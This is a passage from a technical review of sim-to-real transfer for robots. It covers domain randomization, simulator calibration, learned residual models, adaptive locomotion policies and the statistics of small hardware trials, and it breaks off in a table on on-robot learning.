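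Hardware also changes during a day of testing, as motors warm up and batteries drain. If one policy runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, the measured difference between them includes the effect of these changes. In a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, which Abuelsamen summarizes, researchers address this by alternating the policies within one session. They also don't tell the scorer which policy is running, and they write down the success criterion before the first trial and have someone else apply it.

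### OpenAI's cube experiments

In domain randomization, each simulated run draws new physical parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $p(\xi)$, and training looks for the network weights $\theta$ with the best average return:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

The best-known early test on hardware is *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. According to Abuelsamen, OpenAI counted a target as reached when the block was within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of it. The score was the number of targets reached in a row.

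With all randomizations, the policy reached a median of 13 targets on the real hand. The median was 0 without any randomization, 2 without random physical parameters, and 2 without the effects the team had added because the physics engine omitted them. Removing the random sensor noise made a less clear difference, but OpenAI kept the noise because it mattered when a camera system estimated the block's position.

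The large gap between 13 and 2 is strong evidence that the first two groups of randomizations mattered for this hand. But the robot ran only one trained policy per setting, so the experiment does not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI moved on to a cube with turning faces. Each trial used a fixed sequence of 43 goals, made up of 26 face rotations and the 17 flips of the whole cube they required. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which OpenAI considered as difficult as solving it. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on a single goal or reached 50 goals.

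The best policy completed at least half the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. OpenAI announced these figures as success rates for scrambles that take 15 and 26 rotations to undo. Only about three configurations of a Rubik's cube require 26, so the 20% figure applies to nearly the worst case. However, each policy had only ten trials, so the percentages represent six and two successes, with 95% confidence intervals of 26% to 88% and 3% to 56%.

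Performance on single goals is also good, despite the low success rate for the full sequence. If all 43 goals were equally difficult and independent, a 96.3% success rate on each would give 20% for the whole sequence. A 3.7% failure rate per goal therefore matters a great deal for a robot that has to complete long tasks.

### Widening the ranges automatically

In the Rubik's cube experiments, the policies trained with manually chosen ranges failed to transfer to the real hand. The more successful policies were trained with *automatic domain randomization*, which starts with narrow ranges and adjusts them during training. The program sets a parameter such as friction to the edge of its current range and measures the policy's performance there. It widens the range if performance is good enough and narrows it if performance is too poor.

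This gives the policy easy conditions while it learns the basic movements and harder ones later. Engineers no longer have to guess how wide each range should be, but they still choose which parameters to vary.

The method also complicates comparisons, because a policy that learns faster soon faces harder conditions. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a simulation study of a robot hand turning a large cube, measures the difficulty by the average logarithm of the range widths:

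$$W=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln(u_i-l_i)$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of each range. The study compared its policies at the same level, $W=-0.5$, which corresponds to a typical width of 0.61. Otherwise, the better policy could have scored lower simply because its test was harder.

### When the ranges are too wide

Suppose two fingers hold an object that weighs 2 N. Each finger must press with at least $2/(2\mu)$ newtons, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. At $\mu = 0.5$ this is 2 N, and at $\mu = 0.1$ it is 10 N. If the object breaks at 8 N and training randomizes $\mu$ down to 0.1, a policy that always uses the same grip will either drop the object at low friction or break it. A gentle grip is enough if the range goes no lower than 0.5.

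A policy that infers friction from the first slip can avoid part of this compromise, but at $\mu = 0.1$ no safe grip exists, and simulated runs under such conditions waste training time. OpenAI's block task needed about three years of simulated experience even without randomization, and training was slower in the harder randomized environments.

OpenAI's experiments compared training with and without randomization, so they show that too little variety is harmful but not at what point more becomes harmful. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence about the variety of training objects. They trained policies for a two-handed humanoid to grasp an object and move it to a target, dividing ten objects among the policies in four ways. They then tested each kind of policy in 30 trials on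 the real robot, using an object from its training set.

| Objects per policy | Real successes |
|---|---|
| One | 12 of 30 |
| A group with similar shapes | 19 of 30 |
| A group with different shapes | 27 of 30 |
| All ten | 7 of 30 |

The single-object policies learned fastest in simulation, while the policies for groups with different shapes learned most slowly but transferred best. Lin and colleagues suspect that policies trained on too little variety overfitted to particular shapes, while the policy for all ten objects had already learned less well in simulation. The results show that an intermediate amount of variety can work best, and that learning speed in simulation can be a poor guide to transfer. They don't show how wide a friction range should be, because varying friction may have different effects from varying shape.

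### Calibrating the simulator to the robot

System identification narrows the uncertainty before training begins. Lin and colleagues also ran the study of calibration and grasping that Abuelsamen cites.

The calibration starts from the manufacturer's model of the robot. A program makes many simulated copies of this model and randomly changes their parameters, including inertias, joint limits, joint positions and settings of the physics engine. The real robot runs one set of joint movements, and every simulated copy receives the same commands. The program keeps the copy whose tracking errors are closest to the real robot's, measured by mean squared error. The search takes less than four minutes.

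Lin and colleagues tested whether a better fit helps by comparing the parameter sets with the lowest, median and highest error. They trained ten policies on each set, varying only the random seed, and ran them on the robot.

| Error of the calibration | Grasped the object | Also reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Median | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Highest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

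Ten training runs are stronger evidence about the method than ten attempts by one policy would be. If the best and worst calibrations were equally good, a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The difference between 8 and 3 is less certain, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

The experiment has no group trained on the manufacturer's unmodified model, so it shows that a bad model ruins transfer but not how much calibration improves on the usual starting point. The calibration compared only joint movements and did not measure the friction or weight of the objects. Lin and colleagues represented the objects by simple shapes with randomized properties. An accurate model of the arm evidently mattered even though the model of the object remained crude.

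Calibration could not make up for poor sensing. In another comparison, policies received a depth image of the object, either with or without an estimate of its position. With both inputs, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials of grasping and moving the object and all 10 trials of lifting a large box. With the depth image alone, it succeeded in 2 of 10 grasping trials and none of the 10 lifting trials.

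### Learning what the simulator gets wrong

Calibration can only tune the parameters of equations already in the simulator. A learned correction adds a model, fitted to recordings of the real robot, to capture effects those equations miss. Three well-known systems place this correction at different points in the simulator.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the motor model of ANYmal. Each of the robot's joints contains a motor, gears, a spring and its own control electronics, which together are difficult to describe by hand. The researchers recorded the joints in motion and trained an *actuator network* to predict the torque $\tau$ from recent position errors $e$ and joint speeds $\dot q$:

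$$\tau_t=h\big(e_t,e_{t-1},e_{t-2},\;\dot q_t,\dot q_{t-1},\dot q_{t-2}\big)$$

During training, the policy's commands pass through this network before the physics engine moves the robot. The history matters because a motor's response depends on what it was doing a moment ago. The network corrects the delay and strength of the simulated motors but leaves the contact model unchanged. After training, the real motors replace the network.

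In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues corrected both the motion and the sensing of a small racing drone. They flew the drone, compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and fitted models to the differences, or *residuals*. For the acceleration $a$, the corrected simulator uses

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=a_{\text{sim}}+r(s,u)$$

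where $r$ is the learned residual for state $s$ and command $u$. The model for sensing imitates the drone's errors in estimating its own position from camera images. It produces random errors with a realistic pattern, because the same manoeuvre does not always lead to the same mistake. The team then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

Aljalbout and colleagues credit sim-to-real transfer with a key role in drones that beat human champions. The victories show that the complete system worked at the drone's performance limits, but measuring how much each residual contributed would require flights with policies trained without it.

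*ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the commands of a humanoid robot that imitates athletic human movements. The researchers first trained policies in an ordinary simulator and recorded them on the robot. A second network, $\delta$, then learned what to add to each command so that the simulated robot would move as the real one had:

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

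Suppose a real knee always stops 0.03 radians short of its target. The network learns to subtract 0.03 from the simulated command. When training continues with this correction, the policy learns to command 0.33 radians to reach 0.30. The researchers then run the retrained policy on the robot without $\delta$, and the real knee stops 0.03 short of the 0.33 command, at 0.30.

This approach is limited because changing a command can only produce motions that the motors can cause. If the real robot's foot slips in a way that no simulated command can reproduce, $\delta$ can only approximate the result. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that ASAP was designed for a fixed set of movements, not for unfamiliar surroundings.

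All three corrections depend on what the recordings cover. Further training changes the policy's behaviour and may lead it into situations where the correction has no data, as happened with Singh's learned simulators. Engineers can record the new policy and refit the correction, but each round requires more time on the robot. Wear or a replaced motor can also make the old recordings misleading.

Some companies reduce the sim-to-real error on the robot itself. According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company's humanoid measures its joint torques and corrects them thousands of times a second. This makes the real motors behave more like the simulated ones, so the simulator needs a less detailed motor model.

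### A humanoid that fetches a bowl

FetchMan combines walking, vision and grasping in one zero-shot test. A Unitree G1 humanoid must walk up to a bowl in an unfamiliar room and pick it up, using a camera in its head and another on its wrist. A separate, previously trained controller keeps the robot balanced and moves its legs. The new policy sets where that controller takes the robot, and sends targets to the waist, right arm and gripper ten times a second.

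Rayyan and colleagues first wrote a program that solved the task in simulation using exact positions. It produced 150,000 demonstrations in about as many rooms, equivalent to 650 hours of robot time. Each demonstration had different textures, lighting, camera positions and lens properties, and small random errors in the commands. The policy learned to imitate these demonstrations from camera images.

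Imitation stopped improving at a 67% success rate in simulation, with no measurable gain between 50,000 and 150,000 demonstrations. The program switched from walking to reaching based on an internal signal that the policy could not observe, so the policy often reached for the bowl while still too far away.

Reinforcement learning corrected much of this. The simulator ran each situation eight times from the same starting point and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then reinforced runs according to

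$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of a run, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the eight. If two runs succeed, each gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight have the same result, training ignores them. For this reason, the method hardly helped a policy that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations and began at 40%: too many of its groups contained only failures.

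| | Simulation, full task | Robot, full task | Robot, grasp only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 67 of 100 | 17 of 30 | 16 of 22 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 83 of 100 | 22 of 30 | 17 of 22 |

The policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on the robot (73.3%), with a 95% interval of about 54% to 88%. The improvement over imitation is fairly convincing in simulation but not on the robot, because two equally good policies would differ by five or more successes in 30 trials each more than a fifth of the time. The 83% success rate in simulation may be slightly too high, because Rayyan and colleagues used the same 100 situations to select the best version of the policy and to report its score.

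Two design choices had a much clearer effect. Replacing the image-processing network DINOv3 with SigLIP lowered the imitation policy's success rate from 67% to 42% in simulation and from 17 of 30 trials to 0 of 10 on the robot. Commanding absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position gave 45% success in simulation and again 0 of 10 on the robot. Both variants looked usable in simulation, so a team without a robot would have underestimated the problem. Ten failures in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

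The result covers one type of object. A version for many objects reached 62% in simulation. On the robot it picked up several kinds, but Rayyan and colleagues report no success rate for those trials and describe this version as noticeably less robust.

### Why walking transfers more easily than manipulation

Figure reports that ten of its humanoids walk with the same network without individual adjustment. Rayyan and colleagues cite two advantages of walking, simpler contact and sensor data that contain far fewer numbers than a camera image. A walking robot can also often recover at the next step, while a hand that drops an object has usually failed.

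FetchMan's results fit this pattern. After reinforcement learning, the robot completed the full task about as often as it grasped the bowl from a good starting position, so walking to the bowl seems to have caused few of the remaining failures. However, there were too few trials to rule out a moderate effect.

Precise manipulation remains difficult even for a fixed arm. *AffordSim* (2026) trained policies by imitation in simulation and ran them on a real Franka arm without further training. The best of five methods succeeded in 10 of 40 trials, with a success rate of 40% for placing a banana on a plate but only 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. Lin and colleagues' humanoid did better, with success rates of 62.3% for grasping and moving objects, 80% for lifting boxes and 52.5% for passing an object between its hands. The researchers suspect that the handover rate was lower because it was the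 most dynamic task and they had used only simple randomization for the dynamics.

Simulated scores can also be too pessimistic, so a low score does not prove that a policy will fail on hardware. Abuelsamen describes a robot-arm policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

### What ten or twenty trials can show

A policy that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has an observed success rate of 90%, but its true rate may be quite different. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

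$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}=0.025$$

This gives $p \approx 0.68$. The same calculation for 18 or fewer successes gives an upper limit of about 0.99. The Wilson approximation, which Abuelsamen uses, gives a slightly narrower interval of 70% to 97%. Under either interval, the policy might fail once in thirty attempts or almost once in three.

The interval assumes independent trials and accounts only for chance variation under the tested conditions, not for another robot, a different floor or six months of wear. Papers also report different kinds of uncertainty. FetchMan's "73.3 ± 8.1" gives one standard error, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

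Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 with a real-robot experiment, 70 reported the number of trials and 19 did not. The survey may slightly undercount the papers that reported trials, because an earlier pass found only 55 after its data format missed some counts reported task by task. Among papers that gave the number of trials for each task or condition, the most common number was ten.

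Measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. Comparing two policies can take fewer if they are tested in pairs of trials that start from the same position. The analysis uses only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs would usually be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points if the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. For three tasks, this means 342 trials, or nearly six hours at one minute each, not counting repairs.

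Scoring partial progress can further reduce the number of trials needed. A graded score distinguishes a robot that drops the object just before the goal from one that never moves. Abuelsamen cites a study by Snyder and colleagues in which it took 80 trials to establish a difference using only success and failure, but 18 using graded scores.

### Selective reporting and different definitions of success

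Researchers often train several policies and report the best. If they select it by its results on the robot and report those same results, the success rate will be too high. Suppose ten policies all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten trials. The best will succeed in 74% of its trials on average. Running new trials with the selected policy removes this error. Even then, the result describes the best policy, not what another laboratory should expect from a single training run. Lin and colleagues' overall success rates, for example, come from the best policy for each task.

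Company demonstrations usually contain even less information. Figure's announcement includes a video of the ten walking robots but omits the number of trials, the distance walked and the number of falls. The video shows that the transfer is possible, but readers cannot use it to estimate how often the robots fail.

Papers can also define success differently for the same task. One of the grasping studies in Abuelsamen's survey requires the robot to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. For turning an object in the hand, the permitted error ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 radians (about 6 to 23 degrees). DexTrack reports its results under two sets of limits, and the success rate for the same runs can differ by nearly 20 percentage points depending on which set is used.

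Papers' descriptions of training can be unreliable too. Abuelsamen compared papers with their published code and found that one project's code used a range of joint noise four times wider than its paper stated. Another paper described random pushes on the object, but the published settings had a force of zero. The experiments may have used other settings, so these differences do not show that the results are wrong. But anyone who repeats the training with the published code could get a policy with different robustness and wrongly conclude that randomization had helped or failed.

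## Adapting to a new environment without retraining

A policy can avoid some of the compromises of domain randomization if it infers the current conditions while the robot moves. Most legged robots cannot directly measure friction, the weight of a load or motor wear, but all three change how the joints respond to commands. For example, a knee that stops further below its target than usual suggests that the robot is carrying something.

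An adaptive policy therefore combines the current observation $o_t$ with an estimate $\hat z_t$, computed from the last $k$ observations and actions:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(o_{t-k},a_{t-k},\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi(o_t,\hat z_t)$$

A new load changes the history, which changes the estimate and then the actions, while the weights of both networks, $\phi$ and $\pi$, stay fixed.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

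Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *RMA*. They developed it for the A1, a 12 kg quadruped made by Unitree, and trained it entirely in simulation, in two stages.

In the first stage, an encoder network compresses 17 privileged quantities into eight numbers, $z$. These quantities are the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the local ground height. The policy receives $z$ along with the robot's own measurements and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so $z$ comes to represent the differences in conditions that call for different actions. Training took about 24 hours and 1.2 billion simulated steps.

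The 17 quantities aren't available on the real robot, so the second stage trains an estimator to predict $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, or half a second of movement. The simulator provides the correct $z$, and training minimises the squared error $\|\hat z-z\|^2$. Data only from robots that walked with the correct $z$ would contain no stumbles, so Kumar and colleagues let the simulated robot walk with the estimator's own predictions, which were poor at first, and trained the estimator on the resulting data.

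On the robot, the estimator replaces the encoder. The estimator runs 10 times a second, and the policy runs 100 times a second using the latest estimate. This division suits the A1's small computer. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that turned the whole history into actions, but it produced an unnatural gait in simulation and could run only 10 times a second on the robot.

### Trials against policies that do not adapt

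Kumar and colleagues tested three trained policies per method in simulation, with 1,000 runs each. Friction, load and motor strength changed at random about once a second, so about 40% of the half-second histories contained a change.

| Method | What the policy receives about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Correct $z$ | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Estimated $z$ | 73.5% |
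| Ordinary randomization | Nothing, and trained that way | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimation | Estimates of the 17 quantities | 56.5% |
| Adaptation switched off | Nothing, though trained with $z$ | 52.1% |

Five indoor trials per task on the real A1 compared the adaptive policy with the manufacturer's controller and with the same policy without its estimator. With the adaptive policy, the robot crossed a foam mattress and uneven foam every time and stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. It also carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. The manufacturer's controller failed on the uneven foam, and its performance began to decline at 8 kg. With the estimator switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kg.

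The hardware trials show that this policy needs its estimator, but they probably exaggerate the benefit of adaptation, because a policy trained to rely on $z$ is at a disadvantage without it. Ordinary randomization is a fairer baseline, and in simulation the advantage over it was 11 percentage points instead of 21. Kumar and colleagues did not make this comparison on hardware because they limited the number of baselines to avoid damaging the robot.

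Outdoors, the robot using the adaptive policy walked through sand, mud and tall vegetation without failing. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% on the steps of a hiking trail. It had no camera, and some of its failures came from sudden drops on the steps or from rocks that blocked several legs at once.

### Stepping onto a slippery surface

Suppose the A1 trots from concrete onto oil. It weighs about 118 N and stands on two feet at a time, so each of those feet carries 59 N. If the gait requires each foot to push backwards with 12 N, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.2. At a coefficient of 0.1, friction can supply only 5.9 N, and the foot slides.

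Within 10 milliseconds of the robot stepping from concrete onto oil, the policy receives unusual joint angles and speeds and can begin to correct them, but it still uses the estimate for concrete. The estimator runs again within 0.1 seconds, when at most 10 of the 50 time steps in its history come from the oil. After 0.5 seconds, the whole history comes from the oil, and a robot walking at 0.35 m/s has moved 17.5 cm. The estimate can change sooner because a slip looks very different from normal walking.

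Kumar and colleagues tested a similar case by pouring oil on a plastic sheet and wrapping the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. In one run they analysed, at least two of the eight estimated numbers changed after the first slip. The robot then returned to roughly its earlier rhythm with slightly higher knee torque, and the two numbers stayed at their new values while the ground remained slippery.

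The delay can be much longer if the change has no effect that the robot can sense. A foot that pushes sideways with only 4 N would not slip on this oil, and its joints would move as they do on concrete. Until a foot slides, the robot can infer from its motion only that the friction coefficient is at least the ratio of the sideways force to the load, which is 0.07 here. A robot standing still on ice therefore cannot detect the ice through its joints, however good its estimator is.

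How much delay a robot can tolerate depends partly on its height. If a body with its centre of mass at height $h$ starts to tip from rest and nothing corrects it, a small tilt $\theta_0$ grows as

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

In 0.4 seconds, the robot's tilt grows fivefold if its centre of mass is 30 cm above the ground and doubles if it is 90 cm above. The policy's ordinary reactions to tilt and joint position have to keep the robot upright until the estimate reflects the new environment.

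Some controllers respond to a disturbance without identifying its cause. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (Wang, Lyu and Wang, 2025) combines a learned policy that handles the leg movements with a conventional planner that recalculates the forces on the feet about 500 times a second. The planner needs a simplified model of the robot but no history-based estimator.

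### Physical parameters or learned codes

An *explicit* estimate consists of physical quantities, such as a mass of 5 kg. A *latent* estimate, such as Kumar and colleagues' $z$, consists of numbers that are useful for control but have no fixed physical meaning. Engineers can inspect an explicit estimate and compare it with a measurement. A latent estimate avoids distinctions that the data cannot support. For example, if a weak motor and a heavy load make a leg sag in the same way and require the same correction, the latent estimate doesn't need to distinguish them.

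*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds on a robot arm that pushed a box to a target. The box's mass and two friction coefficients varied, as did its centre of mass in a second experiment. One estimator learned to predict the true parameters. A second learned a latent code that helped another network predict the next state, and a third learned a code that directly improved the policy's actions. The table gives average success rates on the real arm for three training runs per method. Each test used 60 trials across twelve combinations of box and surface.

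| What the estimator learned from | Centre of mass fixed | Centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 69% | 32% |
| True parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Prediction of the next state | 78% | 48% |
| The policy's objective | 78% | 31% |

When the centre of mass varied, explicit estimation produced a lower average return than the policy without an estimator, although the paper's abstract claims an advantage for adaptive policies in every setting. One of the last method's three training runs failed even in simulation, while its best run reached 63% on the robot. With so few training runs, the results suggest that next-state prediction has an advantage but don't establish it.

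Squared-error training may explain part of the weakness of explicit estimates. For a history $h$ and true parameters $c$, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the values that fit the history:

$$\phi^{*}(h)=\mathbb{E}[c\mid h]$$

If the history fits a centre of mass 4 cm to the left or 4 cm to the right equally well, the estimate that minimises squared error is the middle, which is certainly wrong. The policy then pushes the box as if it were balanced. It also cannot detect that the estimate is uncertain, because it receives a single value. Kumar and colleagues' estimator also minimises squared error, so it has the same weakness.

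A longer history can reduce such ambiguity but takes time to collect. In experiments with a simulated pendulum, Iannotta and colleagues found that most estimators did slightly worse with 30 recorded transitions than with 10. They attribute this to the start of each run, when a policy that takes a long history as input has to act on an incomplete one.

### Networks with memory

A third design has no separate estimator. The network carries an internal memory from one step to the next, and training on the task determines what that memory stores.

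In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used this approach for quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. They trained 1,000 teacher policies, each for a different simulated drone, and then trained one student to imitate them all. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and training the student took another two. Unlike its teachers, the student has to infer the drone's properties from its recent flight, but only those that affect how the drone flies, such as the ratio of thrust to weight.

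The student has 2,084 parameters and runs on the drones' small onboard processors. Eschmann and colleagues tested it on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg and report that it adapts within milliseconds. Adapting is probably easier in flight than in walking, because every change in motor speed immediately affects the drone's motion, whereas friction becomes apparent only when a foot slides.

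Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, gave a walking policy a much longer memory. Their network is a transformer, the type used in large language models, and can use up to about 18 seconds of past movement. They trained it on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. A training episode could contain several attempts, and the network kept its memory after a fall. Training was based on the total reward across all attempts, so the policy could benefit from using an early failure to improve a later attempt.

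Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not used in its training. They measured progress towards a goal from 0 to 1. The policy scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained for each robot. A transformer given the robot's exact geometry but only a 64-step memory scored 0.78. A GRU, an older type of memory network, scored 0.37 with the same training. A GRU has no fixed memory limit, so its low score suggests that the network's design matters as well as the length of its memory.

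### Loads and damaged legs

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) returned to a separate estimator to shorten the delay. Their estimator uses 0.4 seconds of history to predict the weight on the robot's trunk and properties of each joint, including its range of movement. They trained it on 36 combinations of load and joint range. When either changed abruptly, the estimates reached the correct values within about 0.4 seconds.

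In simulation, explicit and latent estimates both worked well and generally beat a policy that turned the history directly into actions. This differs from the results for Iannotta and colleagues' box, perhaps because only two properties varied here and both clearly affect walking. The comparison is weak evidence about LocoFormer's long memory, because Li and colleagues describe the direct policy as using the same kind of short history as their estimator.

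They then tested explicit estimation on a real 15.7 kg Unitree Go2, with ten trials per condition. The paper reports success relative to its best result, which was 80%. The corresponding counts follow.

| Change to the robot | Without estimator | With estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Front leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Front leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
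| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Software restricted the leg's joints but left them some movement, although the paper's abstract describes stable walking with "a fully locked leg". At the tightest limit, the robot still failed in seven of ten trials. Differences as large as those in the first and last rows would arise by chance about 2 to 3% of the time, compared with around 20% for the other two rows. The trials were also short, averaging 13 seconds and 2.4 metres in the best condition.

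The baseline is weak, as it was in Kumar and colleagues' hardware trials. It is the same policy, given the description of an undamaged, unloaded Go2, which is wrong for every row of the table. A policy trained to tolerate these changes without a description might do better.

### Seeing the ground before touching it

A camera can show a robot the ground before it steps there. *VOCALoco*, a system for the ANYmal-D robot by Wu, Danesh and colleagues (2025), uses depth cameras to map the ground up to 2 m ahead. The robot has separate policies for walking, climbing stairs and descending them. For each policy, one network predicts the chance of crossing the next 1.5 m safely and another predicts how much energy the policy will use. The system rejects policies whose predicted chance of success is too low, then runs whichever remaining policy has the lowest predicted energy use. At 0.6 m/s, the speed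 used to collect the training data, the robot takes more than three seconds to cover 2 m.

The networks learned from simulated terrain and receive only its shape, so they give an icy step the same rating as a dry one of the same height. The robot's cameras also cannot see the floor beyond the top step when it climbs stairs, so Wu and colleagues fill the gap with the last height the cameras measured. This keeps the system from rejecting every staircase, but it would also make a hidden drop look like level ground.

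A robot can use contact with the ground to correct a misleading camera image. *CART* (Singh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines cameras with body and joint sensors on Spot, a quadruped made by Boston Dynamics. The system adjusts the robot's speed and body height every 0.4 seconds, while Spot's built-in controller moves the legs. When Spot walked over snow-covered grass, the ground looked like snow in the images but supported the feet more like grass. As the robot walked, the system's internal representation moved from its snow cluster to its grass cluster. This correction took a few steps, so the robot has to approach doubtful ground slowly enough to survive a wrong first guess.

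Singh and colleagues report 22% better stability on unseen outdoor terrain, averaged over comparisons with Spot's three built-in gaits and another navigation method, with seven traversals each. They measure stability by how little the body rolls, pitches and turns, rather than by falls. Reducing this motion also makes camera images steadier. Some individual measures did not improve. On flat ground, for example, the average pitch angle was 0.03 radians with every method.

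### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers call at least three kinds of condition "unseen": a new value inside the training range, a value beyond that range, and a phenomenon the simulator never contained.

| Meaning | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New value inside the range | 5 kg on the Go2, trained with up to 7 kg | 5 of 10 trials |
| Value beyond the range | 12 kg on the A1, trained with up to 6 kg | High success rate |
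| Phenomenon missing from the simulator | Foam under the A1, trained on rigid ground | All trials |

These categories describe what a test can show, not how hard the test is. The Go2 failed half its trials with a load within its training range, while the A1 crossed foam that its simulator could not represent. Foam may require less correction than a heavy load.

Eschmann and colleagues report unusually clearly which of their test drones fell within the range of simulated properties. Nine of the ten real drones did, but the tenth did not because it had a flexible frame. They also tested a drone with more than twice the highest thrust-to-weight ratio used in training. Liu and colleagues doubled their randomization ranges and found that performance in simulation kept improving over several seconds of experience. This suggests that policies can adapt to more extreme values, but every test condition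 still followed the simulator's equations.

Other cases are harder to classify. LocoFormer kept a real four-legged robot walking on three legs after one knee locked. Liu and colleagues had not included locked knees in training, but they had randomized the joint limits, so a locked knee resembles an extreme case of that variation. The oily sheet that Kumar and colleagues used may have been inside the training range, since they had simulated friction coefficients down to 0.05.

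CART's unseen terrain may have been a new route, but it included grass, concrete and gravel, and Singh and colleagues had collected real training data on all three. The real-world system also learned from recordings of the real Spot robot, so its result is not evidence of transfer from simulation.

An estimator trained in simulation has no output to indicate that conditions are unlike any it was trained on. When a foot sinks into mud, the estimate moves towards whichever simulated conditions produce similar joint movements, perhaps weaker motors. The robot copes if the response to weak motors also works in mud. But if a wire catches a foot, the drag could resemble a heavy load. Li and colleagues' policy responds to a load by lowering the body and keeping the feet on the ground longer, which could leave the robot pulling against the wire.

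A network that predicts the next state, like the one Iannotta and colleagues used in training, could help detect such cases. If its predictions are still wrong after the estimate should have settled, the robot is probably facing conditions that weren't simulated, and it could slow down or stop. Engineers would have to choose the error threshold on real hardware, because sensor noise and ordinary simulator errors also cause prediction errors.

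## Learning on the robot after deployment

A policy with fixed weights can respond quickly to a change. Li and colleagues' estimator, for example, recognised a new load within 0.4 seconds. But such a policy can only use responses it learned in simulation, and robots change in ways that simulators rarely include. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that friction, material fatigue and repeated use alter a robot's stiffness and add play to its joints. On-robot learning can correct for such changes by updating the policy, a controller's dynamics model, or the simulator used to retrain the policy.

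### Updating the policy

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, had a Unitree A1 quadruped learn to walk without any simulated training. A laptop repeated the following loop 20 times a second:

1. The policy chooses target angles for the twelve joints, and the robot moves.
2. The laptop stores the state, action, reward and next state with the earlier data.
3. It updates the critic 20 times and the policy once, using samples from the stored data.

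The critic predicts $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. Each update moves this prediction towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the measured reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action that the current policy would choose there. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher predicted returns. Because the critic can reuse old data, the robot needs far fewer steps than it would with the method that Rudin and colleagues used in simulation.

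The robot spent the first minute making random movements. In each of four runs on foam tiles, it learned to walk from fewer than 20,000 time steps, or about 17 minutes of data, and took about 20 minutes in total. It also learned on a memory-foam mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. These runs started from random weights. Fine-tuning a simulation-trained policy is closer to learning after deployment. Smith and colleagues list one earlier project that did such fine-tuning, training for a million steps in simulation and then for about an hour on an A1.

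*Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm that needs only one critic update per step, so an ordinary laptop could keep up with 40 actions a second. The title refers to eight minutes of raw training data. Whole sessions, including evaluation, took 17 to 33 minutes, because people had to pick the robot up after falls and turn it around at the edge of the training area. The table compares policies that chose joint angles directly with policies that adjusted a built-in stepping rhythm.

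| Task | Policy controls | Top speed | Falls | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, office | Joint angles | 0.85 m/s | 15 | 25 min |
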